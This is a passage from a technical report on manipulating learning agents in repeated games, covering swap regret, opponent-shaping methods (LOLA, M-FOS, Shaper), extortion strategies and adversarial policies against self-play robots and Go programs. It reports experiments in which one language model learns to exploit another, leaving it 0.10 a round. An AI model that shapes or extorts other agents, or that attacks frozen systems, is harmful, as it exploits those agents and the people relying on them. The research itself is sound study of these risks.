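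The opponent ends with about 900 points, or 0.9 a round (how the learner breaks ties can change this by a few points). It earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, which it uses to push Mid's total so low that the total takes the whole second half to recover.

The learner has no ordinary regret. It earned 0 in total, and its best single actions, Mid and Right, would also have earned 0. Its swap regret tells a different story. Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by consistently replacing each action it played with another:

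$$\text{SwapRegret}(T) = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big]$$

where $f$ names a replacement for each action. In all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, the opponent played Bottom, so Mid would have earned 1 a round. Replacing Right with Mid gains 450 points, or 0.45 a round, and this does not shrink in a longer game with the same proportions.

The learner in the table follows the totals exactly. Exponential weights responds to them more gradually, which helps the learner in a short game. With the learning rate set for 1,000 rounds, it takes a long time to settle on Left, and the opponent loses 2 points whenever the learner plays something else. The same plan would earn the opponent only about 260 points, or 0.26 a round. The theorem is about long games, and 1,000 rounds is not especially long for a learner that adjusts this slowly. Over 100,000 rounds, with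 the rate set for the longer game, the plan would earn about 0.8 a round.

In this game, the opponent's gain also does not come at the learner's expense. The learner earned 0, the same as it would have earned if the opponent had committed to playing Top and Bottom with equal probability.

In other games, a strategic opponent can take more from the learner. Hartline describes the original result by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller designs auctions for a mean-based buyer whose value for the item varies from round to round. Suppose the item is worth 2 or 3 to the buyer with equal probability. The best fixed price is 2, which earns the seller 2 a round and leaves the buyer an average of 0.5. By manipulating the buyer's learning, the seller can collect nearly all of the item's average value of 2.5 and leave the buyer almost nothing.

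### Why a swap-regret learner resists

A learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it moves from Left to Right in round 551, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. After one round, that record has −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right. The 500 rounds of Top count only towards Left's record, so Mid looks better almost immediately. Once the learner moves to Mid, an opponent that keeps playing Bottom loses 2 points a round.

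The general proof uses the same idea, grouping the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each sizeable group is nearly a best response to the mix of moves the opponent made in those rounds. The opponent could have committed to that mix from the start, so it cannot have averaged noticeably more than $V$ in that group. Since this holds for every sizeable group, it also holds for the whole game.

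It also explains why a learner with only two actions is safe. Apart from always playing one action or always playing the other, the only swap is to exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them equals the sum of the gains from the two single-action plans, so a learner with no ordinary regret also has no swap regret.

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The new learner runs $k$ copies of the old one, one for each action, and each copy recommends its own probabilities. The learner then chooses overall probabilities $\alpha$ such that the chance of consulting the copy for an action equals the chance of playing that action:

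$$\alpha_a = \sum_{b} \alpha_b\, q_b(a)$$

where $q_b(a)$ is the probability that copy $b$ recommends for action $a$. For example, if the first copy recommends its own action with probability 0.8 and the second copy recommends the first action with probability 0.6, the learner plays the first action with probability 0.75. Each copy then updates on the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of its own action. Since each copy has low regret on its own share of the game, no replacement for any action would have gained much.

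The protection slows learning somewhat. For three actions and 1,000 rounds, Hartline's bounds are 0.066 per round for ordinary regret and 0.115 for swap regret.

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a learner non-manipulable if an opponent, whatever its payoffs, gains nothing in the long run by adapting its play instead of using one fixed strategy. In two-player games, a no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret.

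A learner that avoids manipulation may still earn less than it could with another algorithm. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, found that when two swap-regret learners play almost any game where every equilibrium requires some player to randomise, at least one of them could earn substantially more by switching to its best commitment. Zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception. In some games, a player facing a swap-regret learner can earn more, and never earns less, by settling for low ordinary regret instead of low swap regret.

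A learner that knows nothing about its opponent's payoffs still has a good reason to minimize swap regret. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) studied which algorithm such a learner should commit to and found that no-swap-regret algorithms are in a certain sense Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. Mean-based algorithms such as multiplicative weights lack this property (*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, 2026).

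If the learner does have a probability distribution over the opponent's possible payoffs, it can use this to do better. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), by the same three researchers, shows how to build an algorithm that comes close to the best possible result against an opponent that responds optimally to it. An opponent model is useful again here, though it predicts the opponent's payoffs rather than its next move.

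### Where the protection runs out

The guarantee can take a long time to have any effect. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a tiny amount, say 0.01, if it answers Up with Right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner that best-responds never answers Up with Left. But a learner with swap regret of 0.005 a round can make that mistake half the time, which gives the opponent 0.5 a round. For a learner designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound falls to 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds. The learner learns this slowly because it loses so little by making the mistake.

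Low swap regret is also not enough to protect a learner from exploitation in games where players have private information or move in sequence, such as auctions and poker. In 2025 Arunachaleswaran and colleagues identified a stronger condition, low profile swap regret, that is necessary and sufficient for this protection in a broad class of such games. They also found efficient algorithms that achieve it, whereas minimising every kind of swap regret in these games is intractable.

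The problem changes when one opponent faces several learners. The opponent can then gain by using a pattern instead of fixed probabilities, even if each learner has no swap regret, as a small example from Collina and colleagues shows. Two learners each earn 1 by matching the opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent earns 1 when the learners differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and differ about half the time. If it chooses at random, even with a fair coin, one number comes up more often by chance, both learners lean towards it, and they differ less often.

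The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 a round, so the example establishes only that the problem exists. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the learners jointly, but every learner must follow the same procedure and compute a Nash equilibrium in each round. They also prove that no fast method can work in all games unless there is a fast way to compute Nash equilibria, and most theorists doubt that there is one.

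When an advertiser has a fixed budget, what it spends in one round limits what it can bid in later ones. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that a learner in this position loses even the usual guarantee of low regret against every opponent. The paper proposes the more modest goal of a learner that an opponent cannot manipulate and that has low regret over any period when the opponent's play is stationary.

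### What the opponent has to work out

An opponent that knows the game and the learner's rule still has to find a good plan. It may have to give up points now to earn more later, like a pool shark who loses a few games before playing for money. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to describe opponents that mislead a learner which counts their past moves.

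The method computes the opponent's best plan exactly if the opponent has few actions, because the learner's behaviour depends only on how often the opponent has played each action, not on the order. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 possible pairs of counts, which a laptop can search easily.

Finding the opponent's best plan gets much harder as the number of actions grows. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, for a broad range of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best plan's, unless P = NP. Zero-sum games are easier because an opponent can do nearly as well as possible by best-responding to the learner's current probabilities in every round.

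The hardness result gives a learner little protection, because it concerns worst-case games and nearly optimal plans. In the thousand-round example, a simple plan that changed move once beat the Stackelberg value by a wide margin. Uncertainty about when the game will end may be a bigger obstacle for the manipulator. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites work on repeated contracts in which such uncertainty reduced the manipulator's advantage.

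#### The cost of probing

An opponent that does not know the learner's payoffs has to find its best commitment by experiment. It can play one mix of moves for a while, see how the learner settles, and try another. Brown and colleagues calculated how many rounds this takes, which depends mainly on how quickly the learner forgets.

Some algorithms, such as online gradient descent, keep regret low over every stretch of the game, not just the whole game. They respond quickly to a new mix, so the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of tests, while for no-regret learners in general it may grow exponentially. Both results assume that each reply the learner might make is best against a reasonably large range of mixes. Without that assumption, finding the best commitment can take exponentially many tests even if the learner best-responds immediately.

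Brown and colleagues then constructed a family of games in which this difference is unavoidable. The learner has some "safety" actions that do fairly well against a mixture of the opponent's moves and earn the opponent nothing. A mean-based learner keeps playing these until a single opponent move dominates the whole history, so each test must be longer than the last by a constant factor. If the first test takes 10 rounds and every later one takes as many rounds as all the earlier ones together, 20 tests take more than 5 million rounds, compared with 2,000 if each test took 100 rounds.

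In these games, an opponent facing any swap-regret learner can get close to its Stackelberg value in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but it needs exponentially many against one mean-based learner. The long memory that lets an informed opponent manipulate a mean-based learner can therefore also stop an uninformed opponent from finding even its best commitment. The opponent can find that commitment more easily against a swap-regret learner, but it can't gain more than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

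Recent work tries to reduce how much the opponent has to probe. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) has the opponent look for a commitment that only needs to be the best among similar ones, and *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers an opponent that starts with machine-learned advice. An opponent that already knows the learner's payoffs does not need to probe.

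## Can an opponent steer how another agent learns?

The opponent that beat a mean-based learner spent 500 rounds changing which action the learner favoured based on its totals, then profited from the change. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns or adapts, as well as for their immediate reward. It also works against agents that learn by adjusting a policy's parameters, and the shaping agent can learn to do it by trial and error.

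### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose two agents have policies with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and expected returns $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. If agent 2 is a naive learner, it changes its parameters in whichever direction raises its own return:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. This step depends on $\theta_1$. Agent 1's policy therefore affects its return in two ways, through the current game and through the direction in which agent 2 moves next. A naive learner takes only the first into account.

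Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learning rule, known as LOLA, that takes both into account. Agent 1 maximises its return after agent 2's next step, which for a small step is approximately

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

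The crucial move, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, is to treat $\Delta\theta_2$ as a function of $\theta_1$. Substituting agent 2's step and differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1}_{\text{naive}} + \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2}_{\text{shaping}} + \underbrace{\eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1}_{\text{anticipation}}$$

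The shaping term multiplies what agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change. The anticipation term adjusts for the change agent 2 would make anyway. Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored it and found that stable learning depends on both terms.

#### How shaping produces tit-for-tat

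A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the rule at work. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after agent 2 defects and $a + r$ after agent 2 cooperates, so $r$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 otherwise), the long-run averages per round are

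$$V_1 = 1 + 3y - (a + ry), \qquad V_2 = 1 + 3(a + ry) - y$$

Agent 2's gradient is $3r - 1$, so it learns to cooperate if $r$ is above 1/3 and to defect if $r$ is below. If agent 1 is also naive, its gradient is $-1$ with respect to $a$ and $-y$ with respect to $r$, so it stops reciprocating and agent 2 learns to defect.

The shaping term adds $3\eta(3 - r)$ to the gradient for $r$ and nothing to the gradient for $a$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the added term outweighs $-y$ for all values of $r$ and $y$. Agent 1 therefore learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, and agent 2 learns to cooperate.

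In matching pennies, shaping makes an agent more cautious. If agent 1 shows heads with probability $x$, the shaping term is $-8\eta(2x - 1)$, which pulls $x$ back towards 1/2 because the opponent can learn to exploit a preference for either side.

Foerster and colleagues found both effects in their experiments. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so even the agent being shaped did better than it would have with another naive learner. In matching pennies, pairs of LOLA agents settled close to choosing each side half the time, while naive pairs never settled.

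#### What LOLA has to know

LOLA needs to know the other agent's payoffs, its current parameters, the size of its learning steps and that it follows its own gradient. An agent that cannot see the parameters can estimate them by fitting a policy to the other's recent moves, but this works less well. Foerster and colleagues tested both approaches in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but when an agent takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and those that had to estimate them about 60 per cent. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

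The derivation also assumes that the other agent is naive. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes LOLA inconsistent against any other kind of learner, including a second LOLA agent. The mistake does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives a game where it hurts both players. One player picks a number $x$ and the other picks $y$. Their payoffs are $-(x+y)^2 + 2x$ and $-(x+y)^2 + 2y$, so each wants a high number for itself and a low total. Naive learners settle on a total of 1, for a combined payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents with $\eta = 0.1$ settle on a total of about 1.31, for a combined payoff of about −0.82, because each raises its own number expecting the other to lower its number in response.

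The consequences can be far worse in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which each driver scores −100 in a crash. LOLA did well against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each.

Stable opponent shaping avoids the loss in Hutter's example by weakening the shaping term when it conflicts with the rest of the update. However, Hutter found that a LOLA agent can exploit an agent that learns this way. The people who choose the algorithms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both choose the stable method than if both choose LOLA, but each does better individually by choosing LOLA.

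### Treating the other's whole course of learning as one game

LOLA looks ahead by a single learning step. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, looks much further by treating the other agent's training as a game in its own right. One move in this larger game is the choice of a policy for a whole episode of the ordinary game. The other agent then updates, and M-FOS chooses again. Over $T$ episodes it maximises

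$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_1(\theta_1^t, \theta_2^t), \qquad \text{where } \theta_2^{t+1} = f(\theta_1^t, \theta_2^t)$$

and $f$ is the other agent's learning rule. M-FOS needs no formula for $f$ and no knowledge of the other's payoffs. It tries out different ways of playing over many complete training runs and keeps what works. (In the small games it does see both agents' current policies, while in the Coin Game it sees only past play.)

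Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, 2024) point out that steering another agent's learning is an ordinary single-agent problem if that agent's learning rule stays the same. An independent learner treats the other agent's policy as part of the environment, and M-FOS treats the other agent's learning rule the same way. M-FOS's opponent model therefore fails if the other agent changes how it learns.

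In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into a single recurrent network called Shaper. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. Shaper also keeps this memory when a new episode begins, so it can react both to the last few moves and to how the other agent has changed over several updates. The table gives average payoffs per round against naive learners, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues' experiments.

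| Study | Shaping method | Prisoner's dilemma: shaping agent | Prisoner's dilemma: naive learner | Matching pennies: shaping agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | 0.02 |
| Lu and colleagues | M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.20 |
| Khan and colleagues | M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 |
| Khan and colleagues | Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 |
| Khan and colleagues | Good Shepherd, which sees only the last round | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

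The naive learners facing M-FOS and Shaper scored below −2 in the prisoner's dilemma, although always defecting would have guaranteed them −2. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched between rewarding it a little and defecting outright, so the learner was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon. The Good Shepherd gained nothing in matching pennies because it could not change its play as the opponent changed, and the opponent could protect itself by playing at random.

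M-FOS could also exploit LOLA. Foerster and colleagues had found that a higher-order version of LOLA, which anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one, could not exploit ordinary LOLA. This suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit, but M-FOS averaged −0.73 against it, while LOLA averaged −2.09. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two search methods, and only one of them produced an agent that exploited LOLA. With the other, the two agents scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

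When two M-FOS agents played each other, they averaged −1.01, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues had to train the agents against only naive learners at first, then gradually move them on to playing each other.

#### Is a low score evidence of shaping?

Khan and colleagues found that in the Coin Game an experienced agent could take every coin before a beginner reached it. The beginner scored badly because it never had a chance to learn. To rule this out, they recommend checking that a beginner can still learn alongside a fully trained naive agent.

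In a larger game that passed this check, agents moved around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, which determined how they played a prisoner's dilemma when they met. Shaper took most of the coins at the start, especially the "defect" ones, so the beginner learned to cooperate using the coins that were left. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and the beginner earned 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners.

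Shaping is hard to learn when the other agent updates on many games at once. If it learns from a batch of 100, one move in one game accounts for only about a hundredth of the update, so the shaping agent can easily miss the effect. Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule that corrects for this by crediting each move with the later returns from every game in the batch and dividing the weight of the current game by the batch size. It outperformed earlier methods of this kind, which gave the current game too much weight.

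### Extortion without learning

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can claim an unfair share of the payoffs with a fixed policy that looks back only one round. Let $s_X$ and $s_Y$ be the players' long-run average payoffs and $P$ the payoff for mutual defection. Player X can enforce

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

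for a chosen $\chi$ above 1. Whatever Y does, X gains $\chi$ times as much as Y does over mutual defection.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $v_{CC}, v_{CD}, v_{DC}, v_{DD}$ be the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, with X's move first, and let $p_1, \dots, p_4$ be X's probability of cooperating after each. In the long run, X's frequency of cooperation neither rises nor falls, so

$$(p_1 - 1)\,v_{CC} + (p_2 - 1)\,v_{CD} + p_3\, v_{DC} + p_4\, v_{DD} = 0$$

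X chooses its probabilities so that the number multiplying each outcome's frequency equals $\phi\,[(\text{X's payoff} - P) - \chi(\text{Y's payoff} - P)]$ for that outcome, where $\phi$ is a positive constant small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is then $\phi\,[(s_X - P) - \chi(s_Y - P)]$. Since this equals zero, $s_X - P = \chi(s_Y - P)$.

If the payoffs are 3, 1, 4 and 0, with $\chi = 3$ and $\phi = 0.1$, X cooperates with probability 0.6 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects.

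| Y's policy | X's average | Y's average | X's gain over 1 | Y's gain over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Toss a fair coin | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Y does best by always cooperating, even though X takes three quarters of the gain, so a learner that only tries to raise its own payoff will cooperate. X's policy is a less generous form of tit-for-tat, with $a = 0$ and $r = 0.6$ in the earlier example. A LOLA agent with $\eta$ of about 0.14 would learn the same policy in that example, because it would have little reason to reciprocate more strongly once its partner was always cooperating. M-FOS found an approximate extortion policy by itself when Lu and colleagues gave it an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play close to a best response.

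People also give in to extortion, at least from a computer program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human players with programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

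Y can also refuse by always defecting, which in the example lowers Y's payoff by 0.8 a round and X's by 2.4. Refusing is pointless if X's policy is fixed, but if X is learning too, it gives X a reason to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can bring about fairness and cooperation in this way.

Hutter shows how a learner could come to reject an uneven split. One player proposes to split \$10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and the responder can reject the 8–2 split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept it, since \$2 is better than nothing. But the proposer learns to offer the even split whenever the responder accepts the uneven one less than five times in eight. A LOLA responder takes this into account and, from some starting points, learns to reject the uneven split more often.

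### Language models that shape each other

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and each replied with a single token per round. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the outcome of the previous round and updated with PPO after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes in a row. Its prompt also contained a running count of the outcomes so far, so it could follow how its opponent changed from one update to the next. The results are averages per round over five training runs, or ten for some of the naive pairs.

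| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper took nearly everything it could. In the prisoner's dilemma, it quickly reduced its own cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The opponent ended up with 0.10 a round, though it could have earned at least 1 by defecting. The shaper succeeded whether the opponent began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

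The extra information in the prompt doesn't explain the result by itself. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, it gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It did better than its opponent in one version of chicken, but that advantage came from the players' starting tendencies and reversed when the opponent used different labels for its actions.

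In the last two games, shaping helped both sides. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing, and hunting hares is safer. Nine in ten naive pairs settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on stags. The cooperative result in the prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence, because the experimenters raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. With the original payoffs, the shaper used the same abilities to exploit its partner.

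The victims were also fairly easy targets. They were small models with a memory of one round, and the shaper had trained against the same opponents it faced in the final test. In matching pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth, because at the usual rate the learners settled on predictable play. The lower rate probably also made them slower to react to the shaper. Larger models that can talk to each other before they move might behave differently.

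#### Why this does not contradict the no-regret guarantees

In matching pennies, a no-regret learner's average loss shrinks towards zero against any opponent, yet the shaper's victim lost 0.99 a round. Whatever the shaper played, either always showing heads or always showing tails would have earned the victim at least 0 on average, so its regret was at least 0.99 a round, which a no-regret learner could not sustain in a long game. This was possible because the victim learned with PPO, which does not guarantee low regret, though this explanation is an inference from the design of the experiment, since Garcia Segura and colleagues do not discuss regret.

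The guarantee also covers a learner's average over its whole run, provided it keeps learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the scores after training had ended, when the shaper could fully exploit any habits its opponent had learned. The victim's loss is evidence about PPO and how the experimenters used it, but it does not show that every learner can be exploited this way in a zero-sum game.

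### When mutual extortion leads to cooperation

In the experiments with M-FOS, Shaper and language models, one agent updated quickly while another updated slowly and learned to exploit it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that each adapt at both speeds. They are sequence models that adapt in context, so each one reacts quickly to its opponent within a game and changes its weights slowly between games. Each agent can therefore both shape another agent and be shaped by one.

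The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed players. Each fixed player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

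Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that treats the other agents as part of the environment. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and raises the probability of the action that does better. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

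To find out why, Weis and colleagues repeated the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple fixed players. It learned to work out within a game which kind it was facing and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the best response while keeping the larger share.
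3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other's cooperation, the other responded by cooperating more within the game, and the weight updates then reinforced this. With predictive policy improvement, the pair ended up cooperating.

The third result differs from what Press and Dyson's formula implies for two players with fixed policies. If both enforce $\chi = 3$, each player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gain nothing, so they end up defecting. Weis and colleagues' extortioners avoided this outcome because they could still adapt, and each could move the other towards cooperation.

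Two further experiments removed part of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In the first, the agents trained only against other learning agents. Without a variety of opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt. (For predictive policy improvement, this experiment also replaced the initial training games between simple players with random moves, so the change of opponents may not be the only cause.)

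In the second, the agents still met varied opponents but received a description of each simple player's policy, or a signal that they were facing another learner, so they no longer had to infer who the opponent was from its moves. An agent could then presumably respond well to the simple players and still use a rigid policy against other learners, which those learners could not shape.

The explanation fits the A2C results less well. A2C's extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C agent in the second stage also earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen victim, against about 0.9 for the other method. Its play was irregular and may have relied on quirks of that victim. All of these results come from small networks playing one simple game. Weis and colleagues suggest that the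 same process could work in large language models, which already adapt in context and learn from varied data, but did not test any.

### Responsiveness as a risk and a lever

LOLA's shaping term contains $\eta$, the size of the other agent's learning step. If the other agent does not learn or respond, $\eta$ and the shaping term are both zero. In the earlier example, agent 1 then has no reason to reciprocate and learns to defect. An agent that always defects is safe from extortion, but it also gives a self-interested partner no reason to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates is also unresponsive, and it earns nothing from a partner that learns to defect.

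How well a responsive agent does depends heavily on who is doing the steering. With the report's standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a learner that follows its own gradient earns 3 a round with a tit-for-tat partner and 1.8 with the extortioner in the example. The language model facing a shaper earned 0.10. Naive learners respond to incentives without trying to change them, so their partners can decide how much of the gain to share. In the pairs that reached stable cooperation, among M-FOS agents and in Weis and colleagues' experiments, each agent could influence how the other learned or adapted.

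## Why do agents trained against themselves lose to weak but unusual opponents?

Freezing a system's weights before release prevents most opponent shaping, but it also gives attackers a fixed target they can practise against for as long as they like. Researchers have used this kind of practice to train opponents that play badly by any ordinary standard but still defeat simulated robots and superhuman Go programs. These systems had all learned by self-play, against copies of themselves.

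### The opponent inside the search

A self-play agent has no separate opponent model, but it is trained as if its opponents will play roughly as it does. Self-play agents in Overcooked likewise acted as if their human partners would play roughly as they did. In a program that plans ahead, we can see exactly where this implicit model is used.

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a board game in which players take turns to place stones and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. In the standard version, each pass starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

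$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average winning chance the search has found for the side making it. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and $c$ is a constant.

The search uses this formula for both sides, so it predicts the opponent's replies from the program's own move probabilities and position evaluations. Suppose the network gives one reply a probability of 0.95 and rates the opponent's winning chances after it at 0.5. It gives another, unusual reply a probability of 0.001. If $c$ is 1 and untried moves start with a value of 0, the search first tries the unusual reply after about 250,000 visits to the position. It then soon drops that reply unless the network rates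 the resulting position as good for the opponent.

During self-play these predictions are sound because the opponent's policy really is the agent's own, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out.

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, perfect self-play would also produce a policy that no opponent can exploit. Any policy in such a game averages 0 against itself, so if it is a best response to itself, no other policy can average more than 0 against it. A policy with this property is an equilibrium, and idealised versions of self-play provably reach one.

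Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, give several reasons why self-play may leave an agent exploitable in practice. In games like rock-paper-scissors, learning can cycle between strategies. Even without cycles, an algorithm can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. An agent also gets little practice in positions that rarely arise when it plays a copy of itself.

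Some researchers expected these problems to fade at high levels of play. In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. They trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could play without limit against its victim, which had stopped learning, but could not see the victim's weights.

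In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

Gleave and colleagues then "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game.

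| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner played as if its opponent never moved. This false assumption made it worse against an ordinary blocker but protected it almost completely from the adversary, which won by controlling what the runner saw. An ideal Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, so the normal runner must have been responding badly to the information it had.

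Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. A randomly moving opponent and a motionless one each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in humanoid sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out, they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games against some victims, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the adversary's success there.

The attack had limits. In sumo a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because an adversary can manipulate only 15 numbers through the simpler robot's joint positions, compared with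 24 for the humanoid.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

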